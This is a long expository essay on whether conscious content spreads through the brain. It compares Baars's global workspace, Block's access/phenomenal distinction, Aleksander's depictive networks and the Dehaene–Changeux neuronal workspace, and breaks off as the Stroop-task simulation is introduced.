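# Whether conscious content spreads through the whole brain: depiction and global broadcast in neural models

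## What it would mean for conscious content to spread

Conscious content is what an experience is of. When a person looks at a table and sees a red cup on the left, the content includes the cup, its colour and its position. Neural models of consciousness are attempts to explain what a network of cells must do for such content to be conscious. Some modellers look for the answer in how part of the network represents the world. The engineer Igor Aleksander, for instance, uses the word *depiction* for fine-grained neural activity that represents parts of the world as lying at places around the organism. Other modellers hold that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to memory, speech, planning and many other processes at once. If both groups are partly right, depicted content should spread through the brain, but it is not obvious what that would involve.

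Suppose a person sees a red cup on the left of a scene. Light from the left drives visual cortex in the right half of the brain, so one would look there first for the content about the cup. Even there, the content is spread across several areas. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, points out that different areas of visual cortex are sensitive to colour, shape and motion, which leaves neuroscientists to explain what ties the redness to the cup and not to, say, a blue plate beside it. The person can also mention the cup, reach for its handle, or remember the next day where it stood. Speech, reaching and long-term memory all depend on tissue outside visual cortex, so either information about the cup is sent to that tissue, or the tissue has some way of retrieving it.

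### Four senses of "spread"

The claim that conscious content spreads through the whole brain can mean at least four things, and evidence that strongly supports one often gives little support to another.

The spread of conscious content may mean only that activity rises in many areas when the person sees the cup. This is *spread of activity*, the easiest of the four to measure. *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2005), describes a brain-scanning experiment by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues. People saw a word briefly, followed by either a blank screen or a meaningless pattern that masked the word. With the blank screen, they could report the word, and activity increased across much of the cortex. With the mask, they typically could not report it, and the increase stayed within visual cortex, although the word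 still affected later responses. But activity could increase across the cortex without the additional areas carrying any information about which word was shown, just as a fire alarm can ring in every office of a building without indicating which room is on fire.

*Spread of information* is the claim that an experimenter could recover something about the content from recordings in many areas. The usual method is decoding, in which researchers train a classifier on brain activity recorded while people looked at known images, then test whether it can tell red cups from green ones, or left from right, in new recordings. If it can, activity in the area varies with the content. Total activity need not rise, because a pattern can change while its sum stays the same. The area may also hold little of the content. If researchers can decode only whether the person saw a cup or a face, the area may carry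 a single bit about a scene that visual cortex represents in great detail.

A much stronger claim, *copying*, is that the same detailed pattern recurs in many areas. The curve of the handle, the exact shade and the position to the left would all appear again in, say, frontal cortex, with the relations between the parts preserved.

Finally, the content might stay where it is but have *availability*, meaning that many processes can use it, as anyone in an office can consult a map on the wall. Unlike the other three, availability is a fact about what would happen if some process needed the content. Block's definition of access, discussed below, requires a content to be "poised" for use, and Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads "poised" as the name of a particular kind of disposition. The shade of the cup can be available to speech even if the person never mentions it. Because a disposition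 may go unexercised, a recording of what each area is doing at one moment cannot establish what is available.

Copying content also spreads information, since an experimenter could decode a detailed copy, but most of the other inferences fail. Kanai (2026) observes in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* that one part of a network may encode activity elsewhere without influencing it. An experimenter could decode a perfect copy of the cup from such an area, even if the copy were unavailable to the rest of the brain and made no difference to what the person does or reports. Kanai also notes the opposite failure, in which a densely connected hub reaches many regions but sends only one redundant signal to all of them.

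Kanai proposes a test for something close to availability. It takes a group of cells and treats everything else as the group's surroundings. One matrix describes which internal states the surroundings can drive the group into, and another describes which of the group's states affect the surroundings. Their product retains only the states that do both, so a group that combines strong receivers with strong senders scores zero if no internal route connects them. In a simulated network of 64 nodes, the measures distinguished a planted four-node mediator from groups that only sent, groups that only received, and a dense hub. They capture how many independent signals get through and how widely, but not whether what gets through resembles a picture or a label.

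The later sections keep spread of activity, spread of information, copying and availability apart.

### Baars's global workspace

The best-known reason for thinking that conscious content spreads comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars. In *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, Baars (1988) compared pairs of conscious and unconscious processes. Conscious processes are slow, error-prone and serial, and they handle little at a time, whereas unconscious processes are quick within their own specialities, can run in parallel, and together have enormous capacity. To illustrate how little we are conscious of at once, Baars describes an experiment in which people glance at a scatter of small unrelated objects and can estimate the number only up to about four to six. Baars argues that this limit holds even for a stadium full of cheering fans, which we seem to experience in great detail, because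 each part of the scene helps to predict the rest and viewers pick up the detail over many eye movements rather than all at once. Anyone who thinks conscious content is a rich depiction needs to address this argument.

To explain the contrasts, Baars proposes that specialised processes for vision, grammar, movement and so on work in parallel and unconsciously, with no central executive assigning tasks. They share a global workspace, a memory that can hold only one consistent message at a time. They compete for it, singly or in coalitions, and the winning message goes out to the whole system. As a first approximation, Baars takes the messages in the workspace to be the conscious ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, divide the workspace's job into uptake (which information gets in), processing (what the workspace does with it) and broadcast (sending it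 back out). They contrast this arrangement with one in which specialised processes communicate directly in pairs.

In the well-known gorilla experiment, people counting one team's passes in a ball game often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the instruction to count is sent to all processors, but information about the gorilla loses the competition and isn't sent out, so the gorilla remains unavailable for report.

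Baars argues that the brain broadcasts mainly because some problems are beyond any single specialist, and there is no way to know in advance which specialists will be able to contribute. His model was Hearsay, a speech-recognition program from the 1970s. Speech is full of local ambiguity. "I scream" and "ice cream", for example, can sound the same, and only grammar and meaning decide between them. Hearsay therefore had separate sources of knowledge post and revise hypotheses in a common store, and it could understand almost 1,000 words from any male speaker in a normally noisy room. Its builders later found a better algorithm for the acoustic part and replaced the program with a more specialised one, Harpy, which no longer needed the common store. Baars likens this to learning a skill, which takes a lot of conscious effort at first and very little once a specialist can do the job alone.

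So broadcast takes a lot of resources, and Baars means it for new or ambiguous cases. He compares it to the search for a child lost in a large city. It makes sense to look around home and school first. If that fails, a message to every inhabitant may reach the few who know something, though most will ignore it. The red cup could matter because someone is thirsty, remembers whose cup it is, or is about to knock it over, and a system that needed each connection wired beforehand would miss any that had not been foreseen. Broadcast can also update many specialists at once, for instance about where one has parked the car.

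Baars saw a problem with how messages compete for the workspace, because a message needs support from other processes to get in but seems to need broadcasting before it can recruit that support. He offered two possible solutions without choosing between them. Messages might pass through a series of smaller workspaces with wider and wider reach, or every candidate might get global access, but too briefly for anyone to report it. Later researchers proposed ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining rise of activity across distant areas once a stimulus passes a threshold.

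A second, less often noticed difficulty is that Baars compares the workspace both to a blackboard and to a television station, which illustrate two different senses of spread. A message on a blackboard stays in one place and is available to many readers, whereas a television station produces a copy of the picture on every set. The difference hardly matters for Baars's purposes, since either arrangement lets specialists respond to a common message. He describes a third that would also work, in which every expert has a megaphone and switching one on switches all the others off. Shanahan, too, treats wide access to information and the broadcast of that information as the same thing. But the difference matters when asking whether a *depiction* of the cup reaches the whole brain, because everyone in a hall can read a blackboard without making a detailed copy of it.

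Baars's evidence for how far broadcast reaches is a mixture in this respect. The most direct evidence comes from E. R. John, who placed electrodes throughout a cat's brain and showed the cat a series of flashes. At first the response to the flashes appeared everywhere, but as the cat got used to them it shrank until only the classical visual pathways responded. This is evidence that activity spread. Because John averaged the recordings in time with the flashes, they show that a flash made a difference all over the brain, but not that distant cells carried any information about it beyond the fact that it had happened. The widespread response may also have another explanation. New stimuli set off an orienting response, which changes the heart rate, the pupils and much else, and Baars concedes that something other than a globally broadcast message may produce those changes.

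Biofeedback is closer to availability. When people hear the firing of a single motor unit (a nerve cell in the spine and the muscle fibres it drives) over a loudspeaker, they can gain control of it within about half an hour, and Baars reports similar results for many other kinds of neural activity. We would expect this if conscious feedback were available nearly everywhere and each local process either responded to it or did not. But a click that marks when a unit fired has almost no content, so the result is evidence of how widely conscious content spreads, and hardly bears on how much detail spreads with it. Noticing errors in speech is probably the most telling case for rich content. A listener who is conscious of a single sentence can catch a slip in its pronunciation, grammar, meaning or tact. Each kind of slip calls on a different body of rules, which needs different facts about the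 sentence, so the sentence must be available to all of them, even if none has a copy of the whole.

### Access and phenomenal consciousness

Whether any of this is about consciousness depends on what one means by the word. Block distinguishes two meanings. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning, in the rational control of action and in speech, though Block does not insist on speech because chimpanzees may have access-conscious states too. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. Block admits to having no non-circular definition of it and gives examples instead, such as how hearing a sound from the left differs from hearing it from the right. Seeing the cup on the left presumably differs from seeing it on the right in the same way. The person can report and act on the cup's position, which is also part of how the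 scene looks.

Access consciousness is defined by what the rest of a system can do with the content, which this report calls availability. Phenomenal consciousness is not defined this way, and Block allows that it could depend on what happens inside a single module. If so, the look of the cup might not need to spread at all.

Block gives an example of experience that seems to come without access. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been making a deafening noise outside for some time. Block describes this person as experiencing the noise all along but gaining access to it only at noon. For the reverse case, access without experience, Block begins with blindsight, in which people with damage to primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field and yet guess correctly about what is there. Block then imagines a patient who learns to prompt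 such guesses at will, and so simply knows that there is an X on the blind side without any visual experience of it. Block does not claim that such patients exist, but uses the case to show that the two concepts differ. Chalmers (1997), in *Availability*, agrees that they do, because one can imagine either without the other.

One process could underlie both access and phenomenal consciousness even though the concepts differ. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read workspace theory as a claim about both, on which information becomes phenomenally conscious by entering the workspace. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* treats that as one possible interpretation, alongside a more modest one that covers only cognitive access. Shanahan thinks Block's examples are faulty and regards research on access as part of research on experience. Whether broadcast is sufficient for experience, or even necessary,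 remains in dispute. Evidence that content is available is evidence about access first, and drawing conclusions from it about how anything looks or feels takes a further argument.

### Format and fidelity

If information about the cup does reach many processes, it still has to be encoded in some format. One possible format is a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points of the scene. The cup occupies a region of the map, and the pattern of active cells shows its outline, size and position. Another is the word "cup", which is the same for a red cup on the left and a chipped white one on the right, and doesn't show where the handle is. A list of features such as "red, cup, left" falls somewhere between the two.

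*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (Yang, 2026) builds a theory of access on this contrast. Yang proposes that sensory and motor areas work with continuous patterns, which carry a lot of information at once but depend on present input. Planning, logic and language work with discrete symbols, which carry far less but can be carried across brain regions, across time and from one person to another. On this theory, conscious access requires translating content from the continuous format to the discrete one, and the content can't be directly reported until that happens. Yang calls the assignment of the two formats to particular brain areas provisional, and the theory is a hypothesis with predictions still to test. If the theory is right, the speech system receives symbols rather than a depiction when someone mentions the cup, however widely that content spreads.

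Baars had already asked what code a broadcast would use. In his core statement of the theory, reproduced in University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), information goes to all other specialists "that can understand the message", which may exclude some. A process that plans arm movements, for example, may have no use for a shade of red. Baars considers the possibility that receiving processes respond only to the most general aspects of a rich perceptual message, namely where and when something is happening. A motor process could then turn the eyes towards the cup without registering that it is a cup. Shanahan holds that the messages in any workspace must be intelligible to the processes that receive them, and that they share common ground because they always concern the situation from one body's point of view. This fits well with depiction, which also places things around the organism,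 but a shared point of view fixes only how a message locates the cup, not how much detail it includes.

Fidelity is how much detail survives when content passes from one process to another. It can vary independently of format. A blurred map has lost detail but is still a map, and a long enough list of coordinates could record the outline of the cup almost exactly while looking nothing like it.

An experiment that George Sperling published in 1960 gives some idea of how much is lost between seeing and reporting. People briefly saw three rows of four characters. When asked to report everything, they got 4.5 of the 12 right on average. When they were told which single row to report only after the display had gone, they averaged 3.3 out of 4, whichever row it was. Since they couldn't have known which row to prepare, about ten of the twelve characters must still have been retrievable when the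 instruction came. Shanahan's explanation is that the layout and some of the details were broadcast during the display, while a fuller image lingered unconsciously in a visual buffer, which faded before more than part of the image could be broadcast.

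## Aleksander's depictive networks

Shanahan explains Sperling's results by which parts of a lingering, unconscious image the brain broadcast. Aleksander, of Imperial College London, starts instead from the image itself, because he thinks people experience whatever certain of their brain cells depict. Most of his theory concerns how a network could form a depiction, maintain it after the input stops, and use it to decide what to do.

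### Five axioms

Aleksander starts by introspecting to identify features of his own consciousness that seem indispensable. For each, he asks what mechanism a system would need in order to have it. He calls these features axioms and published them with his colleague Barry Dunmall in 2003. In his 2024 *Review of* "What is it like to be an AI bat?", Aleksander explains that he wanted to know what a system must have before anyone can argue that it is minimally conscious, rather than to borrow some aspect of consciousness to improve a piece of AI.

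Aleksander (2004), in *Models Consciousness*, a set of tutorial slides, pairs each axiom with a mechanism:

1. *Presence.* One feels oneself to be in the middle of a world "out there". For this, some sensory cells must combine what they sense with muscular signals about where it is.
2. *Imagination.* One can recall such worlds and imagine others one has never experienced. This takes re-entry, meaning feedback connections that keep a depiction going or recreate it without the original input.
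3. *Attention.* One is conscious only of what one attends to. Signals about the location of important events steer the eyes, and internally generated motor signals select parts of an imagined scene.
4. *Planning.* One imagines future events and chooses actions to get what one wants. Re-entry does the work here too, because a network can learn to pass from one depiction to the next.
5. *Emotion.* Emotions affect decisions, and decisions affect emotions. Some structures, perhaps innate ones, continually evaluate what the organism perceives and what it imagines doing.

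Aleksander, Mercedes Lahnstein and Rabinder Lee describe these axioms as starting points for a design, not as premises of a mathematical proof. They claim that the mechanisms are necessary for consciousness, but not that they are sufficient, and they invite other researchers to add to the list. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), from SSAISB, a British society for research on artificial intelligence.

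Even the claim of necessity is a strong one to rest on introspection. The first axiom suits sight, hearing and touch. When one sees a red cup on a table, for example, part of the experience is where the cup is. But a low mood, or the thought that seven is a prime number, doesn't seem to be anywhere, and it is not obvious that a creature with only experiences of that kind would be unconscious.

### Locking

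One of Aleksander's two conditions for a depiction is that each minimal event in the world, such as a speck of red or a short piece of edge, has its own coding in the cells. These codings must combine into larger patterns as the specks and edges combine into a cup. The word "cup" fails this condition because no part of the word stands for the handle.

A photograph would meet that condition but not the other, which Aleksander calls "out-thereness". Things seem to be out in the world and to stay in place when the eyes move, even though their images slide across the retina. Aleksander proposes that this happens because a cell's response to what the eye senses also depends on signals from the muscles that point the eye. He calls this dependence "locking".

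Suppose a person's head stays still and a blue plate lies 13 degrees to the right of straight ahead. Let *g* be the direction of gaze and *r* the plate's position relative to gaze, both in degrees, with right as positive.

- At first the eyes point 10 degrees to the right, so *g* = 10. The plate is 3 degrees to the right of where the person is looking, so *r* = 3.
- The eyes then move to 15 degrees, so *g* = 15. The plate is now 2 degrees to the left of gaze, so *r* = −2.

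Different retinal cells respond before and after the eye movement, and from their activity alone one would conclude that the plate had jumped 5 degrees to the left. But *r* + *g* is 13 both times, so a cell that receives both signals and responds most strongly to a sum of 13 will fire for the plate's location wherever the eyes point. It will not fire for a cup elsewhere on the table.

Strictly, 13 degrees is the plate's direction relative to the head. If the head can turn, the cell also needs the neck angle, *n*, and must respond most strongly to a certain value of *r* + *g* + *n*. To register distance, it needs something like the angle at which the two eyes converge. Aleksander therefore counts binocular vision and movements of the eyes, neck and body among the sources of locking. His 2001 meeting abstract, *Conscious Machines?*, adds signals from touching the things one sees.

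The 2004 slides cite thirteen studies as evidence that brains contain such cells. In the earliest, from 1989, Galletti and Battaglini found that the responses of cells in a monkey's visual area V3A depended on the direction of the animal's gaze. Other entries report that viewing distance affects cells in the primary visual area, V1, that arm movement affects cells in area V6A, and that some cells in parietal cortex take account of the head. The slides name eight areas, counting V3 and V3A as one: V1, V2, V3A, V4, V6, V6A, 7a and the ventral intraparietal area. All lie towards the back of the brain, in visual cortex or in the parietal regions that help to guide movement. Another entry refers loosely to all the pathways between vision and movement, which would extend locking further forward in the brain.

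The recordings make a good case that muscular signals reach visual cells in many areas, though two of the thirteen entries concern attention instead. They make a weaker case that each of those areas holds a stable map of the world, because gaze can affect a cell without the cell computing the sum in the example. A cell might respond to anything 3 degrees to the right of gaze, and respond twice as strongly when gaze is at 15 degrees as when it is at 10. Muscular signals affect its firing, so it is locked. But it fires for a plate at 13 degrees when gaze is at 10 and for a plate at 18 degrees when gaze is at 15, so it doesn't pick out one place. A later cell could compute the sum from several cells like this, but finding an effect of gaze in an area doesn't show that the area contains such a cell.

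If they are right, the depiction of the plate is already scattered. Aleksander and Dunmall first published the theory of depiction in 2000, as an extension of the neuroscientist Semir Zeki's hypothesis that separate visual areas make colour, form and motion conscious at slightly different times. Locking could explain how such scattered activity concerns one scene. If a cell in a colour area and a cell in a motion area are both locked to 13 degrees, blueness and stillness belong to the same place without another area to combine them. Aleksander kept this feature in the theory he later developed with Helen Morton. *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness* (Gamez, 2014) summarises that theory: representations of colours, edges and objects are distributed, and motor information and signals about the body's position link them.

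### Re-entry and neurons without weights

A person who looks at a cup and then shuts their eyes can still picture it, though less vividly. Aleksander infers from this that depictive networks contain closed loops that let a pattern of firing sustain itself. The loops may run between cells in one layer or between layers. In the 2001 abstract, he describes imagination as a resonance between layers that partly revives the activity caused by perception. This would explain why imagining a thing feels somewhat like seeing it.

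His simulations show how a loop of this kind can learn. Most artificial neural networks learn by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of their connections, but Aleksander's neurons have no weights. Each one is a small random-access memory (RAM), like those in computers. Its inputs are ones and zeros that together form an address, so a neuron with three inputs has 2³ = 8 possible addresses, from 000 to 111. To train the neuron, the experimenter presents a pattern and stores the desired output, 1 or 0, at the address it forms. When the same pattern returns, the neuron looks up the stored value and outputs it.

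A plain memory has no stored output for an unfamiliar address, so the neurons in these models also generalise. A neuron responds to an unfamiliar address with the output it stored for the most similar familiar one, meaning the one with the most digits in common. If it has learned to output 1 for 111 and 0 for 000, it will output 1 for 110, which differs from 111 in one digit and from 000 in two. If it has learned nothing, or if the two nearest stored addresses are equally close but have opposite outputs, it chooses its output at random.

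In what Aleksander calls iconic learning, perception supplies the desired outputs. Aleksander's *Review of* "The Evolution of Consciousness Theories" (2024) describes a network whose inner states are "forced by perceptual mechanisms". While the cup is in view, each cell has to take and store the value of its own small part of the perceived pattern. The learned states are therefore likenesses of what the network perceived, not arbitrary codes for it.

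Three cells are enough to show what happens next. Let each cell receive the outputs of all three.

- During training, the input first holds the cells at 101, so the first and third are on and the second is off. At address 101 the cells store their own values: 1, 0 and 1.
- The input then holds them at 010, and at that address they store 0, 1 and 0.
- Now the input stops, with the cells at 100. This differs from 101 in one digit and from 010 in two. Each cell gives the answer it stored for 101, so the network moves to 101.
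- At the next step the address is exactly 101, and the network stays there.

The loop has completed a fragment and then sustained the result with no input. Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee describe something similar when a person sees a well-known face, where the whole image "snaps in" before the eyes have visited every feature. Storing sequences takes hardly any more machinery. If the cells receive 101 as feedback during training while the input forces them into 010, they will store 010 at the address 101, and from then on 101 will lead to 010. A child who has learned to pick up a pencil can imagine the whole movement because each depicted moment has come to call up the next.

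The example also shows how re-entry can lose detail. Suppose 100 represented something new, a cup with a chipped rim, rather than a fragment of 101. The network would still replace it with the familiar cup. While the real cup is in view, the input can correct this, but after that the network can only settle into, or pass between, states it has learned. So when a brain regenerates a depiction by feedback, whether later or in another area, it may not recover every detail of the original. How much it recovers depends on how many patterns the network has learned and how different they are from each other.

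### Attending, planning and choosing

On Aleksander's account, attention is mostly unconscious. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, drives many eye movements. It can respond to detail just outside the centre of vision, to signals from visual cortex about what is missing from the scene, or to a sudden noise. The person is aware only of the resulting depiction. Internal attention reverses this process. Because cells are locked to eye-position signals, the brain can recall what is on the left of a remembered scene by generating the signal for looking left.

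To show how planning and emotion could work together, Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee describe a "kernel" architecture with four modules. The perceptual module P depicts the current scene. The memory module M recalls earlier experience and imagines actions, and each of its states has three parts:

*m* = (*α*, *ρ*, *ε*)

Here *α* is an action, *ρ* is the remembered result of that action, and *ε* is the emotion that went with the result. The emotion module E turns *ε* into a number that measures how much the organism wants the result. When the number passes a threshold, E sends a signal, *z*, that holds M in its current state and prepares the action module A to perform the action.

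The three researchers illustrate this with a restaurant that offers pizza, pasta and salad. M represents each dish in turn, and E adds up the feelings attached to it. E then adds a random score so that mixed feelings, or none, can still lead to a decision. To get this score, the researchers counted how many of ten untrained neurons, which fire at random, were on. They arbitrarily set the threshold at 7.

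| Dish in mind | Pleasure | Lack of guilt | Total | Random score needed | Chance of deciding on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 or more | 82.8% |
| Pasta | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 or more | 62.3% |
| Salad | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 or more | 62.3% |

With these numbers, most diners would choose whichever dish they considered first, with a modest advantage for pizza. A higher threshold would make them hesitate more. The researchers compare the threshold to a mood, with a low threshold in someone hungry and relaxed and a high one in someone anxious and picky.

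Aleksander and his colleagues built the model to answer a well-known argument about free will. Benjamin Libet had asked people to lift a finger whenever they liked and to note the position of a dot moving round a circle when they became conscious of wanting to. A change in brain activity, the readiness potential, came about 350 milliseconds before the conscious wish. The psychologist Daniel Wegner concluded that the feeling of having caused one's own action is an illusion. In the kernel, someone in Libet's experiment has already depicted lifting the finger, and only the timing is undecided. With no feelings to compare, the random score has to reach 7 unaided, which happens 17.2% of the time. Aleksander and his colleagues equate the resulting *z* with the readiness potential, and M's freezing with the conscious decision. The model shows that an unconscious trigger can precede a conscious decision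 while the earlier depicted intention still contributes to the action. It doesn't explain the size of the delay, because the researchers assume that M takes about half a second to react.

Aleksander's group built other models with the Neural Representation Modeller, a program that Dunmall designed and that Aleksander compares to a Meccano set for brain regions. Between 1998 and 2003 they modelled imagining colours and shapes, recognising faces through a series of eye movements, planning how to stack objects, and the visual problems of people with Parkinson's disease. In 2002 they also built a mobile robot. It depicted the scene from its own point of view, recalled things to which it wasn't attending, attended to a colour of interest, and then chose a target and went to get it. In Aleksander's view, the robot meets the first three axioms and half of the fourth.

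In these implementations, computer screens displayed the depictions, so an observer could see what the machine was perceiving or imagining. A list of numbers describing a cup would not form a recognizable picture on such a screen. The display is therefore a good test of whether a network's states have the detail and layout of a scene, but an observer can recognize the picture whether or not the network experiences anything.

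### Whether a depiction is felt

Critics object that this kind of work explains how a system represents the world but not why representing it should feel like anything. Chalmers calls the second question the hard problem. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, lists Aleksander's five mechanisms among the cognitive characteristics associated with consciousness, and distinguishes modelling such characteristics from trying to build a machine that has experiences. Gamez remarks that a simulation of fear may differ greatly from fear, just as a program can model the price of gold without containing any gold.

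In one of several replies, Aleksander considered in 2001 the objection that a robot with all his mechanisms might still be a zombie, which behaves well but lacks some ingredient X that would make it conscious. He proposed that the builder should try to show that X is unnecessary, while the critic has to prove that it is necessary, which no critic had yet done. This seems a fair rule for debate, but the lack of such a proof is not evidence that depiction is enough, and Aleksander himself claims only that his mechanisms are necessary.

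Aleksander also suggested that when people describe their consciousness, including its colours, they are describing the neural activity that has out-there properties. If so, explaining that activity would leave nothing more to explain. But the critic denies that consciousness and this activity are identical. Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee offer some support for the identity by arguing that if sensation implies a mechanism, it is at least feasible to assume that the mechanism implies sensation. This argument is weak because a mechanism could be necessary for sensation without being sufficient for it, just as fire needs oxygen but oxygen can be present without fire.

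For more empirical support, Aleksander cites a mathematical model of the visual system by Paul Bressloff, Jack Cowan and colleagues, which predicted the geometric patterns that people report after taking certain drugs. He concludes that one can explain sensation mechanistically without appealing to anything special about biology. The work shows that a model can predict the structure of an experience, for instance that someone will see a spiral. A critic can accept that and still ask why the person experiences anything at all.

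By 2007 Aleksander's emphasis had shifted to virtual machines. In *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines* (2007), he uses the example of the calculator on a computer screen. It adds and multiplies as a pocket calculator does, and we can discuss its sums without knowing anything about the computer's chips. He suggests that we can discuss sensations in the same way, as features of a virtual machine that many different physical systems could run. This is a reply to those who think that only living tissue can feel, but it is a weaker reply to Chalmers, whose question arises for any description of what a system does, virtual or not.

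*Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008), a collective review in which a single author assessed each paper, raises a different objection. The reviewer of Aleksander and Morton's paper thought that depiction builds in too much. To feel oneself at the focus of a world out there, one must have some sense of being *here*, and that looks like self-consciousness, which is more than just having experiences. The reviewer did not regard this as damning. Aleksander might not mind either, since his slides treat the self as something that emerges when depictions of sensing, imagining, attending and feeling combine. But if the reviewer is right, an animal with visual experience and no sense of its own position would lack depictions, and the theory would imply that it was not conscious.

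### How far a depiction extends

Aleksander treats only part of the network as conscious. In the 2007 paper, he divides a mental state into sub-states, which are the states of several interacting machines, and gives a phenomenal character only to the sub-states of fine-grained networks that depict the world and the organism in it. In the kernel, P and M are depictive but E and A are not, so the person is not conscious of the random process that tips a decision, even though it can determine what they do.

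When a person sees a red cup on the left, P depicts its position, its handle and its exact shade of red. M can hold a likeness of that state because it learned its states from P's. This is close to copying in the sense defined earlier, although M need not recover every detail. When the person considers picking up the cup, E evaluates the emotional part of M's state and returns a strength of wanting. If the wanting is strong enough, A receives the imagined action as a set of commands to the muscles. Neither E nor A receives a picture of the cup. All four modules are active and affected by information derived from the cup, but only P and M depict it.

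Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee suppose that fear, pain and pleasure start as internally generated signals that must reach the depictive areas "in order to come into consciousness". This reverses the direction in Baars's account, where a message becomes conscious by going out from the workspace to everything else. The slides do mention one global influence, that of emotion on depictive structures, but it acts on depictions rather than broadcasting their content. In this it resembles *z*, which can freeze M's state without carrying any information about what M depicts.

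Aleksander's axioms do not require depictions to spread through the whole brain. Locked cells in eight or more areas would form a depiction that is wide for the visual system, but that would not mean the depiction is sent anywhere else. The idea that the brain broadcasts depicted content to memory, speech and planning combines Aleksander's theory with Baars's, and anyone who holds it has to say whether locking is preserved when the content is broadcast.

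Aleksander's attitude to workspace theory has been mixed. He and Morton applied the same tests to his kernel and to Shanahan's embodied model of Baars's workspace. They asked whether one could ascribe a first-person point of view to each model, and whether it could explain how things seem to the machine in a form the machine can use for action. According to the review by Aleksander and colleagues, the two concluded that phenomenology can be considered at several levels of mechanistic description, which leaves room for both architectures. Imperial College London's page *Emeritus Professor Igor Aleksander, FREng* lists a 2011 commentary titled "Workspace theories are alive and well".

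Aleksander is more critical of the usual form of workspace theories. The Imperial page describes a project on "non-reductivity", which starts from the complaint that most work on machine consciousness reduces it to algorithms, while events in the brain are dynamic and emergent. In the 2024 review of consciousness theories, he classes global workspace theory as algorithmic. He suspects that knowing and feeling emerge from dynamic neural models, though he adds that he may be totally wrong. He does welcome discussion of the neural version by Dehaene and colleagues, so he seems to object mainly to descriptions of broadcasting that leave out what the neurons are doing.

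### Broadcasting codes: IDA and LIDA

The workspace model that differs most from a depictive network is probably IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent. The computer scientist Stan Franklin and colleagues at the University of Memphis built it for the US Navy. IDA negotiated new postings by e-mail with sailors at the end of a tour of duty, a job that human staff used to do. In Aleksander's description, a sailor's needs and the possible postings compete for the workspace, and the broadcast produces the advice that the sailor receives.

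IDA takes its architecture from Baars. Its competing specialists are small programs that each do a narrow job. LIDA, its successor, adds learning, so a broadcast also changes what the system remembers and how it later recognises things and acts. Both systems broadcast coded information. IDA might broadcast the sailor's rank, the date of the move and the cost of travel. LIDA represents a scene as a structure of nodes and links, so the red cup would appear as a node for "cup" with links to "red" and "left".

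Any program that knows the vocabulary of such a code can use the message at once, and the message reaches every receiver unchanged. But the code leaves out anything the vocabulary has no term for. In the kernel, P and M preserve the layout of the scene, but the kernel has no means of sending that layout to anything else. IDA therefore broadcasts content without depicting it, while the kernel does the reverse. A system that did both would need receiving processes that can read a depiction, which neither design includes.

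Franklin did not claim that IDA explained sensations. According to Aleksander (2007), his claim was functional: a user might attribute consciousness to the program because it did a job that a human needs conscious deliberation to do. Franklin and colleagues later went further, in a passage reproduced in the University at Buffalo course notes *Franklin quotes* (2009). They observe that mammals share the features we associate with subjective consciousness, and ask why it should not extend to artificial systems "that process information in much the same way". The notes object that this assumes consciousness depends on how a system functions and not on what it is made of. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman, for example, attributes consciousness to neuropil, the tissue between the cell bodies in grey matter. Aleksander's simulations depend on the same assumption, since their neurons are entries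 in a computer's memory.

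## The Dehaene and Changeux simulations of conscious access

A brain has no equivalent of IDA's software, so a neural version of Baars's theory must specify which cells do the broadcasting and why they broadcast only one thing at a time. Dehaene and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux have been developing such a version, the *global neuronal workspace*, since the 1990s. Their simulations are much closer to real neurons than IDA is, but they represent the world in even less detail.

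### The workspace as a circuit

In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) conclude that the workspace must be a population of neurons scattered across many brain areas. They reason that a person who is conscious of something can evaluate it, remember it, act on it or describe it, yet no single area receives connections from all the others.

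The rest of the circuit consists of specialised processors, from sensory areas such as V1 to areas that extract categories and meanings. Cells in a processor connect mostly to cells nearby, so much of what the processor computes stays inside it. Long axons connect workspace neurons in distant areas to each other in both directions. Most of these axons come from pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the six-layered cortex. Dehaene and colleagues therefore propose that an area contributes to the workspace in proportion to the share of its pyramidal cells that lie in those two layers. That share is especially high in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and in inferior parietal cortex. In a later review, Dehaene, Changeux and Lionel Naccache also name association areas in the temporal lobe and the cingulate cortex. On this theory, conscious content spreads widely but unevenly.

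The workspace exchanges signals with five kinds of processor. Perceptual circuits supply information about the present, long-term memory about the past, and evaluative circuits about what is good or bad for the organism. Motor circuits, including those for speech, use the workspace's content to guide action, and attention circuits help select among incoming signals. The workspace's descending connections carry out this selection by amplifying some processors and suppressing others. Workspace neurons also inhibit one another, through intermediate cells, strongly enough that only one pattern can be active at a time. In a lecture at the Collège de France in February, Dehaene (2026) still described the workspace as having limited capacity and taking its input from a single coalition of processors.

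Baars left open how a message can gain support before it has been broadcast, and the descending connections suggest an answer. If workspace neurons amplify the processor cells that excite them, a message can gain access and support together, a little at a time.

### A network that learns the Stroop task

Most people can easily read the word "green" when it appears in red ink, but find it harder to ignore the word and name the ink's color. This is the Stroop task, and Dehaene and colleagues chose it because it contrasts an automatic process with an effortful one.

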